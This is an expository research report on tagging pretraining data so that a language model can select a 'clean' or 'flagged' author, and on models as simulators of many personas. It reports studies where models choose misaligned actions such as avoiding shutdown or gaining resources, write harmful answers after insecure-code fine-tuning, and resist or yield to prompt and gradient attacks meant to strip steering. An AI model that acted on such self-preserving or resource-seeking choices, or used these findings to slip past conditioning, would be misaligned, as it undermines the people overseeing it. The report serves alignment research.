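The block is part of the program that draws the tokens, so it doesn't change the probabilities the network computes. Anyone who runs the same weights with a different program can leave it out. The block is also weak evidence that the network sometimes produces the tag, since there would otherwise be no reason to block it.

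### Web addresses and larger models

Gao and colleagues repeated the toxicity test with models of 1.6 billion parameters and a tag not designed for the purpose, the address of the English Wikipedia. They generated 4,096 texts, once with only a start marker and once with the address in front, and scored them with the same classifier, keeping the sampling settings the same. The address lowered average toxicity for a model trained with web addresses as tags. It also lowered toxicity for an ordinary model, though by less, presumably because ordinary web pages contain addresses too. They describe toxicity as several-fold lower in the tagged model with the address than in the ordinary model without it.

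This training used no toxicity labels. The address selects an encyclopedia, and encyclopedias contain few insults. Wikipedia supplied only 0.256 percent of the documents in the corpus, so an author can be rare and still be distinct enough for a tag to select. The last 10 percent of training, 16 billion tokens, had no addresses, yet the address still selected the encyclopedia afterward.

The same network's quiz answers also changed with the address it was given. On a test of everyday knowledge, it got 54.7 percent right with no address, 60.9 percent with the address of the trivia site FactMonster, and 53.6 percent with that of 4chan. Even invented addresses helped a little. With names such as factquizmaster.com, the network's average over ten tests rose from 56.7 to 57.2, while an ordinary model's rose by 0.1. No training document came from that site, so no distribution in the corpus corresponds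 to the tag. The network must have relied on the words in the name and their resemblance to real addresses.

These models need a block less because they weren't trained to produce addresses. But each document had only one address, at the top, and it isn't repeated as the text grows.

Korbak and colleagues mention Google's PaLM 2 (2023), a much larger model, as follow-up work that got good results on toxicity with control tokens in only a fraction of the pretraining data. According to *Dolma*, Google used Perspective API, an automatic scoring service, to find toxic text, but did not state the threshold or how long the scored passages were. Those two choices determine which text is tagged as toxic, and so which author the tag selects. Outsiders therefore can't tell which distributions of text the tokens separate.

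In 2026, Castillo and colleagues trained the largest recent model with detailed tags, which has three billion parameters. They trained it on 500 billion tokens, about 150 times as many as the models of 2023, though only 54 billion of the tokens were distinct. Minder and colleagues trained at the same scale that year, but mainly added written reflections to the documents rather than labels.

Castillo and colleagues label each segment of roughly 256 tokens with the features it does and does not show, and the model also learns to predict the features of the next segment. When the model writes, it uses those predictions as tags, on average about a dozen features it predicts will appear and a dozen it predicts will not. To steer the model, the program blends a chosen set of features into the predictions at every segment. Korbak and colleagues had to suppress their model's predictions of the next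 tag, but here the predictions allow the model to write without supervision. Even after blending, the model's own predictions can still influence which author comes next.

Labels this detailed take a lot of compute to produce. Korbak and colleagues could argue that scoring the data takes little compute compared with pretraining, because they used a small classifier. Castillo and colleagues used 5 to 10 percent of their compute budget for labelling, and they estimate that labelling enough text to avoid repetition would take about half as much compute as the pretraining run.

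### What a score under the clean tag measures

The drop from 0.0141 to 0.0011 is between two networks, one trained with tags and one without. It doesn't by itself prove that the tag selects anything, because training with tags might have made the whole network milder. Better evidence comes from changing the tag while keeping the weights fixed, as Gao and colleagues did with addresses and Keskar and colleagues did with control codes. Any difference in the output can then only come from the tag.

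A score under the clean tag is an average over the texts that the model writes there. If s(x) is the toxicity of text x, then, leaving aside the adjustments to the sampling,

score(clean) = Σ q(x | clean) · s(x)

This formula does not include q(x | flagged), the distribution under the flagged tag. In the two-author example, the model that learns both authors and the model that writes like the clean author under both tags behave identically under the clean tag, so no number of samples drawn under that tag would distinguish them. For the same reason, the low toxicity of the filtered and tagged models in the 2023 experiments does not show that they learned the same things.

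It takes a further assumption to get from the clean score to the flagged one, and the assumption makes matters worse for anyone who hopes that the flagged author is absent. If the model fits the whole corpus well, the scores under the two tags must average out to the score of the corpus:

score(corpus) = P(clean) · score(clean) + P(flagged) · score(flagged)

The ordinary model's score of 0.0141 can serve as a rough value for the whole corpus, and 0.0011 as one for the clean text. The flagged text must then score about 0.027 if it makes up half of the corpus, or about 0.13 if it makes up a tenth. For a given corpus and share of flagged text, a lower score under the "good" tag means a higher one under the "bad" tag. Korbak and colleagues sampled their tagged models under the "good" tag, so they did not test this prediction. It could be tested without new training by sampling the same models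 under the "bad" tag.

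## What the model does when the tag is missing or the context contradicts it

If a program leaves the tag out, an ideal model infers the author from the text so far. If the tag and the text disagree, for example because a user supplied text that no clean author would write, the outcome depends on how reliable the tags were in training and on whether the training data ever paired that tag with that kind of text.

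### Inferring the author from the text

Without its tags, a corpus is a mixture of everything its authors wrote. An ideal model averages over those authors, as it did over Wikipedia and Reddit:

p(next token | text) = Σ p(next token | text, a) · p(a | text), summed over authors a

The last factor is the posterior over authors, the probability of each author once the model has taken the preceding text into account. It follows from Bayes' rule, in the form that Keskar and colleagues used to rank likely sources:

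p(a | text) ∝ p(text | a) · p(a)

If a network's predictions match the corpus, they must equal the result of this sum, even if the network does not keep a list of authors or carry out the sum itself.

In the two-author example, every word had its own tag, and the neighbouring words gave no information about its author. Suppose instead that a single author writes each document, and that the flagged author writes 10 percent of them. Before the first word, the odds that the flagged author is writing are 1 to 9. The flagged author is 16 times as likely as the clean one to write a cruel word (0.8 / 0.05), so each cruel word multiplies the odds by 16. One cruel word raises the probability that the flagged author is writing from 10 to 64 percent, and a second raises it to about 97 percent. Each harmless word divides the odds by 4.75. After one cruel word and two harmless ones, the probability is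 7 percent, slightly below the initial 10 percent.

As the posterior shifts, the probability the model assigns to a cruel word rises from 12.5 percent at the start of a document to 53 percent after one cruel word and 77 percent after two.

When the model writes without a prompt, its own words also count as evidence of which author is writing. A cruel word that comes up by chance makes another more likely, and most texts soon settle into one author's style. Averaged over many texts, the posterior probability of the flagged author stays at 10 percent, so an ideal model without a tag writes a tenth of its documents as that author.

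### What a clean tag is worth

The tag enters this calculation as one more piece of evidence:

p(a | tag, text) ∝ p(text | a) · p(tag | a) · p(a)

If the tags are always right, the flagged author never receives a clean tag. The middle factor for that author is therefore zero, and the product stays zero however much cruel text the context contains. The model still gives cruel words a probability of 5 percent, even after a hundred of them in a row.

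If the labeller misses a tenth of the flagged author's documents but never flags a clean one, 910 of every 1,000 documents carry the clean tag, and 10 of those come from the flagged author. The probability that the flagged author wrote a document with the clean tag therefore starts at about 1.1 percent.

| Cruel words so far | Flagged author, no tag | Flagged author, clean tag from a labeller that misses a tenth | Flagged author, clean tag that is always right |
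|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.1% | 0% |
| 1 | 64% | 15% | 0% |
| 2 | 97% | 74% | 0% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 98% | 0% |

This tag divides the odds on the flagged author by 10, but one cruel word multiplies them by 16, so a single word outweighs the tag. A better labeller helps, but to keep the flagged author's probability below 50 percent after three cruel words, it must miss no more than 0.22 percent of that author's documents. Each further cruel word requires a miss rate 16 times lower.

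The calculation assumes that the labeller's mistakes are random, but real mistakes follow patterns. An automatic scorer seldom misses a page of common insults, so a clean tag in front of such a page is stronger evidence than the table suggests. The scorer more often misses sarcasm, rare slurs or insults in another language. If it passes nearly all text of that kind, a clean tag is almost no evidence against such text, and the model continues it much as it would without a tag.

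Even with a perfect tag, the posterior can still shift among the authors within the clean text. Court reports and crime novels may both count as clean, and they contain more cruelty than kettle reviews do. If a prompt resembles a threat in a crime novel, an ideal model will continue the novel, even with the clean tag present.

### Whether networks weigh evidence this way

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) proposed that language models implicitly infer a hidden source when they predict text. It found that models learn from examples in their prompt when their training data is a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are random processes that emit symbols while moving between unobserved states. For mixtures that meet certain conditions, *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) proves that the inference settles on the right source exponentially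 fast in both the number of examples and the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between sources.

In the two-author example, that divergence is 2.75 bits per flagged word, so each word from the flagged author moves the log-odds towards that author by 2.75 bits on average. The more that ignoring the difference between two authors raises a network's training loss, the less text the network needs to tell them apart after training.

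Those results concern idealised sources. For a model in ordinary use, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put the formula to a direct test. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether various statements were something it would say, after showing it up to 128 such questions with answers that fitted one persona. There were five personas, among them a psychopath and a moral nihilist. They also added a fixed vector to the network's internal activations, a technique called activation steering, which pushes the output towards or away from a persona. Their equation for the log-odds of the persona is

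log-odds = b + γ · N^(1 − α) + a · m

where b is the prior, N is the number of examples and m is the strength of the steering. The other letters are constants that they fitted to the data. On steering strengths left out of the fit, the predicted probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured ones. The equation also predicted how many examples it took for the persona to become more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97.

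The equation follows Bayes' rule in adding accumulated evidence to a prior, but its exponent departs from the rule. An ideal model would add the same amount of evidence for every example, whereas Llama's log-odds grew more and more slowly. Real networks may therefore be harder to sway than the two-author example suggests, because the tenth cruel word counts for less than the first. But the evidence in this equation grows without limit, so enough of it outweighs any fixed prior. If a clean tag acts like a change in the prior, as steering does here, it would only delay the flagged author's appearance.

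The equation fits averages over many questions better than it fits single answers, and it covers only a choice between one persona and everything else. Steering also had no clear effect on some of the models tested.

Alignment training seems to change the same term, the model's prior over tasks. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted a formula with separate numbers for this prior and for the model's knowledge of each task. For small models trained on five artificial sources in equal shares, the fitted priors were roughly equal. Light further training on one source then shifted the prior strongly towards it and left the knowledge of the other four mostly intact. They also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after alignment training, and found that the training had lowered the prior for harmful behaviour but not the model's ability to pick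 up that behaviour from examples.

It is less clear how far to trust these numbers. Given only the first 5 percent of each learning curve, the Bayesian formula predicted the rest better than three rival formulas. When Arora and colleagues fitted the whole curve, a plain logistic curve did slightly better than the Bayesian formula. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a network computes a posterior, but it is enough to predict what a tagged model will do when the text contradicts its tag.

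### Models trained with tags and tested without them

If a network usually receives the tag during training, it gets less practice at inferring the author. Higuchi and colleagues measured this with their artificial grammars, whose tags revealed up to five levels of rules but were blank in half of the training sentences.

In the test, every network completed a sentence from its opening, with the tags blanked out. The table shows the share of completed sentences that obeyed the rules, pooled over all the grammars.

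| Levels revealed by tags in training | Opening of 5 symbols | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| One | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Three | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Five | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

After five symbols, the networks trained with detailed tags almost never produced a valid sentence. After 25, they matched or beat the network trained without tags. Higuchi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to identify the choice of rules from the networks' internal activations. For the networks trained with three or five levels of tags, the classifiers did no better than chance after five symbols. By 50 or 100 symbols, most of the gap in classifier accuracy between these networks and the untagged one had closed.

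The proposed explanation uses the mixture formula. A network trained with tags gets worse at working out the source of a text but better at predicting the text given its source, because the tag removes some of the uncertainty. A long opening makes the source easy to identify, so only the gain in prediction remains.

Without tags, the four networks had almost the same next-token loss at every reported position, differing by at most 0.0005. This is puzzling because if the networks trained with detailed tags were so much worse at finding the source, their loss early in the sentence should have been higher. A possible explanation is that small errors accumulate when a network continues from its own output, since a single wrong symbol spoils the whole sentence but hardly affects an average over tokens.

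Web text may also behave differently. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that prepending fine-grained metadata to real documents modestly improved how well networks encoded the topic. Networks trained this way on 60 billion tokens matched networks trained ordinarily on 100 billion. The paper tested topics, which a few words usually reveal, whereas the rules of an artificial grammar can take many symbols to infer.

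For a model with harm tags, the grammars suggest that a missing tag matters most at the start of a text. After a few words, an ordinary model would already be imitating a flagged author, while the tagged model might not yet have recognised one. This gives little protection, because the difference disappears as the context grows. Higuchi and colleagues also gave their networks ample practice on untagged text. Korbak and colleagues left the tag off only 1 percent of their training sentences, so their networks may have been worse at reading untagged text, in ways a toxicity score would not reveal.

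### Contexts the tag never accompanied

The column of zeros in the first table is exact only in theory. With perfect tags, the clean author still opens one in 8,000 documents with three cruel words. Ten in a row would open about one in ten trillion, which is too rare to appear in any real corpus. The formula still gives a prediction for a clean tag followed by ten cruel words, but training never tests whether the network's prediction matches it.

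Other combinations of tag and context have no answer, such as the "good" tag followed by a list of email addresses in Korbak and colleagues' adversarial tests. In either case, the network has to extrapolate from contexts it has seen.

A network could learn to select an author in at least two ways, by using the tag alone or by combining it with evidence from the text. Both methods work equally well in training because they give nearly the same predictions and loss when the tag and text agree. Their predictions differ clearly only when a user supplies text that contradicts the tag.

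Training mostly rewards the model for using the text rather than the tag, because a few words of text reveal most of the information in the tag. A model that ignored the tag after the first paragraph would predict the rest of the text almost as well.

Fine-tuning experiments show how networks extrapolate from flagged text when no tag separates it from the rest. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, the share of harmful or hostile answers stayed below 0.4 percent, even when 90 percent of the mix was insecure code. When the researchers asked for answers in the form of code, the share was 22.3 percent for a model trained on 20 percent insecure code and 25.0 percent for one trained on 90 percent.

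Here a feature of the context had the same effect as a flagged tag, although nobody had added one. The mixture formula explains the general pattern, because a request for code makes the source of the insecure code more likely. It does not explain why the answers were worse than anything in the training data and had nothing to do with programming, or why some questions drew the most harmful answers at intermediate shares of insecure code.

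Dubiński and colleagues also studied inoculation prompts. An inoculation prompt is an instruction attached to the bad examples in training. It presents the bad behaviour as acceptable or wanted, so that the network links the behaviour to the instruction. It is effectively a flagged tag written in plain English. As intended, the trained models behaved well on standard questions and badly when the instruction was present. But they also behaved badly after innocent instructions of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning, because the networks had generalised partly from the instruction's form. Training on the model's own outputs, or on examples with written reasoning, reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

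O'Brien and colleagues used a newly invented token for their quarantine context, partly because a model should be less likely to confuse it with something else. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents that explained the token, then trained it to give dangerous advice whenever the token was present. When they tested it without the token, it gave such advice in 21 percent of cases, compared with 49 percent for a model that had the same training on bad advice but had not been trained on the explanations. On broader tests of harmful behaviour, the rates were 17 and 41 percent.

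The token therefore confined much of the behaviour to prompts that included it, but far from all of it. Instructions that resembled those used in training brought more of the behaviour back, even without the token. The benefit did not carry over reliably to models of 30 and 550 billion parameters, and an ordinary inoculation prompt worked at least as well.

In both studies the researchers added the tag late, to models that had already gone through most or all of their training. Tags present from the first step may form sharper boundaries, as the results of Korbak and colleagues on late tags suggest. Still, in all of these tests the flagged behaviour appeared without the flagged tag once the context resembled the text that had carried the tag.

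### A channel the text cannot write to

If the problem is that tag and text never disagree in training, a developer can make them disagree. Castillo and colleagues cut their documents at 15 percent of the boundaries between segments and shuffled the continuations. After a cut, the earlier text still suggests the original continuation, and only the features supplied with the next segment describe the text that actually follows. The features marked as absent at these cuts are ones the original continuation would have shown strongly, so the network learns from them which features to stop predicting.

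They also show why this should help. With the features F available, the lowest possible loss on a segment Y that follows context C is the entropy H(Y | C, F). Without them, it is H(Y | C). The difference, the conditional mutual information I(Y; F | C), measures how much the features reveal about the segment beyond what the context reveals. This is the entire reduction in loss available from using the features, and shuffling increases it by making the context less informative about the segment.

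The features reach the network through a separate encoder. The part that writes the text can read the encoder's output at every layer but cannot alter it, so no prompt can change what the encoder computes from a given set of features. An ordinary tag isn't protected in this way because it is one token among many, and the network's representation of every later word mixes the tag with the text that followed it.

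In the main test, the three-billion-parameter model answered everyday questions while the channel pushed it towards an unrelated concept. When the channel was set to loans and mortgages and the question was why Kobe beef is expensive, the model compared the price to the balance on a high-interest corporate loan. An automatic judge scored how strongly each answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. Attackers then tried to remove the concept by adding text to the question, while keeping the answer fluent.

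Under the first attack, the model kept 92 percent of its concept score when the features came from example texts and 88 percent when they came from a one-sentence description. Two stronger open models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B, kept 26 and 19 percent when given the concept as an instruction in the prompt. Both had trained on more than 20 times as many tokens.

Those two models are a weaker comparison because nobody had trained them specifically to hold on to a concept. Castillo and colleagues also trained Pythia-2.8B, an older model of similar size, on the same steered conversations as their own model, but with the concept written in the prompt. Two versions of it kept 85 and 73 percent under the same attack, so training to follow the concept explains much of the gap between 92 and 26 percent. The channel mattered more when the attacker had access to the network's gradients. In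 that case, the three-billion-parameter model kept at least 81 percent, while the Pythia versions kept 33 to 42 percent.

The cleanest comparison uses smaller models. A 400-million-parameter model with the channel ended the attacks with a concept score between 1.25 and 1.50. An ordinary model of matching size, trained on the same data, ended at 0.83 or less with every steering method. But none of those methods had started above 0.91, so the two models kept similar proportions of their scores. At this size, the channel clearly steered more strongly, but the test does not show that its steering was proportionally harder to undo. The channel also reduced general ability, with a score of 0.15 on a combined measure, compared with 0.22 for the ordinary model.

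It is also unclear how much the shuffling contributes. At the smaller size, it made steering 12 percent stronger at full strength, but models trained without it were about as resistant to the one attack tried. The sample answers that Castillo and colleagues print are about mortgages, rental services and ecology, so they do not show how well the channel would hold back abuse, where an abusive context might influence the model more strongly.

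Even when the text cannot set the features, the network still reads the text, and each prediction depends on both. When nobody sets the features, the model predicts them from what it has written so far, so it again infers a posterior over authors from the context. Castillo and colleagues note that these predicted features add no information to the context, so the lowest possible loss is again H(Y | C). They think an attacker could perhaps manipulate the predicted features, though probably only with access to the network's internals. An attacker who can write directly into those internals can already remove most of the steering.

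Within these limits, selection can be much firmer than it is with a single token at the top of a document, but it still depends on the same knowledge. To mark a feature as absent, the encoder takes the feature's learned vector and adds a second vector that stands for absence, so the instruction to avoid cruelty contains the network's representation of cruelty.

Castillo and colleagues also measured how well the channel could steer answers away from a concept. Reversing the signal that steers towards the concept worked best. Describing the concept's absence in a sentence made the answers express the concept more strongly, presumably because the sentence still named it. Both signals affect the answers only because the network has learned from text containing the concept what such text is like.

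## Language models as simulators of many authors

So far, this report has treated an author as just a probability distribution over texts. Many researchers go further and describe a language model as a simulator that runs characters, including authors. This view makes the tagging argument easy to accept, because a simulator can run one character without losing another. But the training loss can't prove everything the view assumes, so it needs separate evidence.

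### The simulator and its characters

During pretraining, the first phase of training, a network only learns to predict text from its training data. The loss does not depend on any text the network generates, so training does not reward it for affecting the world or for sharing the aims of the people it predicts. Each token counts equally, whether it comes from an arsonist's boast or a fire brigade's leaflet. To predict either text well, the network has to continue it as its author would.

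When a program generates text from the network, the text develops much as the training texts did. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, call the combination of network, sampling program and user interface a simulator. Each character it produces is a simulacrum (plural "simulacra") and exists only while the program runs.

A simulacrum can appear to have a temper, opinions and plans. According to Shanahan and colleagues, the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, just as a weather program simulating a hurricane produces no wind. They give the example of a chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022. Asked for the reigning champions, it names France, which is wrong but is what the character it is simulating, a helpful, well-informed person in 2018, would have said. Likewise, when CTRL generated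 praise for a hair product under one rating and a complaint about a phone case under another, neither mood was a property of the weights.

Shanahan and colleagues point out that the simulator's capacity is at least the sum of the capacities of all the characters, or simulacra, it can produce. Testing one simulacrum therefore gives only a lower bound on the network's capacity. For example, Gao and colleagues' model, with the same weights, answered more quiz questions correctly when prompted with a trivia site's address than with 4chan's.

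Shanahan and colleagues argue that when a user coaxes a polite chatbot into making threats, this shows that a network trained on good and bad behaviour can support disagreeable simulacra, but not that an entity with its own agenda was hiding behind the polite one. On this view, a tagged model's clean and flagged authors are two characters among many, and the flagged author is not the model's real self held back by the clean tag.

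### A tag is a very short prompt

Developers can turn a plain text predictor into a chatbot by putting a hidden preamble before the user's words. The preamble describes a helpful assistant and gives a few sample exchanges, so the most plausible continuation is a reply from someone who fits the description. The preamble is evidence of what kind of document the model is continuing, and a clean tag gives the same kind of evidence in one token. The main difference is that a preamble gets its meaning from all the text in the corpus that resembles it, whereas a tag gets its meaning from the passages the labeller chooses to attach it to.

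Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot's role to the hidden object in a game of twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object does not settle on one. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and each answer rules out more objects. If the player regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well. Similarly, a text can fit more than one character, and Shanahan and colleagues call the set of characters still consistent with it, each with its probability, a superposition.

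A kettle review under the clean tag develops in the same way. The tag leaves thousands of possible reviewers, the first sentence rules out most of them, and a different first sentence would have left a different group. "Selecting an author" is shorthand for narrowing the distribution of possible authors. Kang and colleagues make a similar point about prompts that describe a person by a few traits, which is still more detail than a tag with two values gives. Such a description fits a whole population, so the model will invent contradictory details across two runs, and Kang and colleagues don't count this as an error. To hold a model to roughly one person, they use a long life story or a sample of that person's conversation.

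Korbak and colleagues connected conditional training with simulators in a summary for an online AI safety forum. They argue that a model trained with tags still predicts web text, or simulates the process behind it, so its behaviour is easier to reason about than that of a model trained to maximise a reward. Conditioning on "good" means drawing from the better part of human writing, with no incentive to push the score higher once the text is good enough. They concede that a highly capable model could still simulate malign agents, and they hope that suitable prompts will bring up only well-meaning ones. They also say that a model with control tokens learns from undesirable content too, "because it's required to model the entire distribution".

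In their paper, Korbak and colleagues scored only text written under the "good" tag. When a reader of the summary asked about the "bad" tag, they replied that they had tried it and that the models tended to write toxic text. They gave no scores, so this evidence is informal, but it matters because the same weights produced a different author when the tag changed.

They added that only about the safest 5 percent of sentences had the "good" tag, and the other 95 percent had the "bad" tag. If these shares hold for the toxicity experiment, the averaging formula for the two tags predicts a score of about 0.015 under the "bad" tag, hardly above the ordinary model's 0.0141. An average that low can still include some very toxic texts among many harmless ones. As the very low toxicity cut-off already suggested, the "bad" author is mostly the ordinary web, including its insults, while the "good" author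 is an unusually careful writer.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) extends this idea by treating a language model as a predictor of the world, not just of text. A prompt is then like an observation, and the model predicts what else one would find in a world where someone made that observation. On this reading, a clean tag is the observation that a certain labeller approved of the text. Approved text can come from decent people or from people who know what the labeller looks for.

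According to the paper, careful conditioning is the safest known way to get useful work out of AI systems, up to the level that people could plausibly reach, but it is unlikely to scale indefinitely. The paper lists several hazards, including that the model may predict the output of other AI systems and that its predictions may be self-fulfilling. It also warns that a careless user can easily circumvent the conditioning. This applies directly to tags, which a few words from a user can outweigh.

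### Authors inside authors

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that current models sometimes infer the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent who produced a text, and of other agents mentioned in it. In one of his examples, a model writes about an office worker, Syd, who eats a colleague's lunch and refills the box from the vending machine so the colleague won't notice. The sentence makes sense only if the reader tracks what Syd wants and what the colleague will see.

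Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a similar example in *The Persona Selection Model*. In it, a language model continues a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, and David writes a lukewarm reference that ruins her chances. They argue that to predict this story, a model has to represent Linda, David and the implied author telling it. Both stories are about small betrayals, and neither contains a word that a toxicity filter would flag.

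Clean text also contains stronger material. A court report quotes the defendant's threatening letter to his neighbour, and a respectable novelist spends 200 pages on a murderer's thoughts. The clean author is therefore a distribution that includes other authors, some of whom resemble the flagged one. To predict the clean text, the network has to predict what these authors write too.

The two-author example shows roughly how much pressure this creates. Suppose that 1 percent of the words in the clean text belong to cruel characters, who use cruel words 80 percent of the time, like the flagged author. If the network predicted their lines in the narrator's style, with cruel words 5 percent of the time, it would lose an average of 2.75 bits per word on those lines, or 0.0275 bits per word of clean text. Filtering out the flagged text would not reduce this loss, which is ten times the penalty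 for ignoring a flagged author who supplies 0.1 percent of the corpus.

Fictional villains differ from real ones. A novelist's bully speaks in complete sentences and serves a plot. Suppose he uses a cruel word only half of the time. A network that has seen no other bully and applies his rate to the flagged author loses 0.28 bits per word, while a network that applies the narrator's rate loses 2.75. For this one habit, the network has learned from the novel nine tenths of what it would have learned from the flagged text. For habits that novels seldom show, such as the running jokes of a particular forum, the share would be close to zero.

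How many such characters remain in the clean text depends on how much text each tag covers and what the labeller looks for. A tag for a whole document either keeps the court report with its threat or flags all of it. Korbak and colleagues tag each sentence, so they can flag the murderer's insults and leave the narration clean. But a scorer that looks for offensive wording will probably pass a threat such as "I know which school your daughter goes to". A labeller strict enough to catch every such threat would have to flag a lot of history, journalism and fiction, and the model would then learn little about their subjects under its clean tag.

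### Signs of authors in trained networks

Minder and colleagues define a persona as the hidden characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. A person can write formally at work and casually to friends and still have one persona, because persona and situation together predict the behaviour. Inferring the persona helps a network predict the rest of the text, so training to reduce the loss encourages this inference. Whether networks actually infer personas is an empirical question.

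Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and a third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, none labeled by author. Of the articles the network then generated, 31 percent fitted the first type of author, 33 percent the second, and 36 percent only the third. A simple classifier identified the type of author with 98 percent accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for the first type, 89 percent of its output fitted that type.

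The network as a whole had no consistent set of beliefs, since its training articles contradicted one another. But it had recovered the hidden authors from the text alone, and Andreas could select one of them even though the articles had no tags. Tags are therefore one way to select an author, but a model can learn to represent separate authors without them.

The encyclopedia is tiny and artificial, but Andreas also describes a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues on real product reviews. They trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single unit tracked whether a review was favourable, and it predicted with 92 percent accuracy whether a film review was favourable. Fixing the unit at a high or low value made the network write praise or complaints.

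Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, ask whether networks also sort authors into groups. They trained small networks on arithmetic equations that each began with an agent's name, which is in effect a tag. Every operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 under its true meaning (addition) but 1 under its false meaning (subtraction). In one corpus, two agents used the true meaning at least 80 percent of the time for every operator, and two others used it at most 20 percent of the time. In a second corpus, each agent was truthful about different operators, so no truthful group existed.

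They then trained classifiers to predict from the network's activations whether its next answer would be true, and tested them on operators that the classifiers had not seen. This worked when the corpus contained a truthful group and was harder when it did not. In another test, the training data showed new agents using only some of the operators. When the corpus contained a truthful group, the network gave more probability to the true answer for the missing operators if the agent had been truthful on the others. Without such a group, the results varied widely.

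The training loss does not determine what a network predicts for a tag in situations that never occur with that tag, but these networks based their predictions on similar authors. If a developer deletes everything a flagged author wrote about one subject, the network may therefore still have a good guess about what that author would have written.

The evidence from Joshi and colleagues is weaker for natural language. They tested Alpaca, a small chatbot, on questions that invite popular misconceptions. A classifier used the model's activations on the question alone to predict whether the answer would be truthful, with a score of about 65 percent at best. It may have relied on the question's style or a false assumption in it. After further training on true answers to some of the questions, Alpaca's share of truthful answers to the others rose from 39 to 74 percent, as judged by another model.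 Training on false answers lowered it to 10 percent. Because the questions covered unrelated subjects, Joshi and colleagues conclude that the training acted on a general truthful persona. They also mention another possible explanation, that many of the questions rest on a false premise and "no" is often the right answer. On a second set of misconceptions, human judges found that truthful training raised the share of truthful answers from 54 to 59 percent, a change well within the margin of error.

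### Changing who answers by default

A chatbot's assistant is another character, and the web has many stories in which AI systems deceive or attack the people who made them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects how a model behaves when the prompt describes it as an AI assistant.

They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. One model trained on ordinary web text, and a second on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. Two more trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, which described AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other. Each of the 4,174 test scenarios had two possible actions, and the misaligned one offered some advantage, such as avoiding a shutdown or gaining resources.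 The synthetic documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training data | Scenarios covered by synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

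Tice and colleagues changed what they call the alignment prior, the distribution of behaviour that a pretrained model draws on when a prompt gives it a particular persona. In the terms of the tagging argument, the extra documents changed which author answers by default without removing any author. The model that chose badly 9 percent of the time had trained on all the same depictions of hostile machines as the model that chose badly 45 percent of the time, and the loss had rewarded it for predicting them. Adding good characters worked much better than removing bad ones, and doing both worked about as well as only adding.

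The drop from 45 to 9 percent could partly be recall, since each covered scenario had thousands of documents describing the right choice. The drop from 40 to 6 percent on scenarios the documents didn't cover is better evidence of a general change. Both results come from a choice between two printed options, and a model might write differently when it has to come up with its own action.

The effect persisted after further training on conversations, including safety examples. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on well-behaved examples. But after the same further training, the model that had read extra stories about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one, which doesn't fit well with the idea of a simple prior. Tice and colleagues suggest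 that seeing more bad behaviour early in training makes that behaviour easier for later training to target, which is consistent with what Li and colleagues found with 4chan posts.

Tice and colleagues added descriptions of good characters to the training text, while Minder and colleagues added first-person reflections written in the voice of one. These reflections follow a written set of principles and appear in about a tenth of the training documents. The researchers annotated as much harmless text as harmful text so that the voice would not become tied to harmful subjects. They write that this installs the wanted persona "among a multitude of other personas", which accurately describes what a tag can do.

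After further training on conversations in the same voice, the models trained on reflections from the start followed the principles better than ordinary or filtered models did. They also chose the risky option less often in moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. Adding the reflections only near the end of pretraining made the models harder to attack but did not help with the dilemmas. All of these gains depended on what Minder and colleagues call persona binding, and they shrank when the later conversations did not match the voice of the reflections. The simulator view predicts this, because a character in the repertoire affects an assistant's behaviour only if something leads the network to use it.

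### Whether "simulator" says more than "predictor"

Someone could accept all of these results and still find the word "simulator" unnecessary. A language model predicts which token would come next in its training data, and careful attention to what is in that data can explain the same behaviour without characters or engines. This objection has some merit, particularly where the simulator picture leads people to imagine a faithful simulation of the world. Even if a model understands kettles well, what it writes about them under a clean tag depends on which reviews the labeller approved.

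The many-authors picture adds the fact that the training data comes from many agents whose aims conflict. This is a good reason not to look for a single set of goals in a pretrained network. The picture also leads to experiments that researchers would be unlikely to think of from the loss formula alone, such as looking for a group of truthful agents in a network that does arithmetic.

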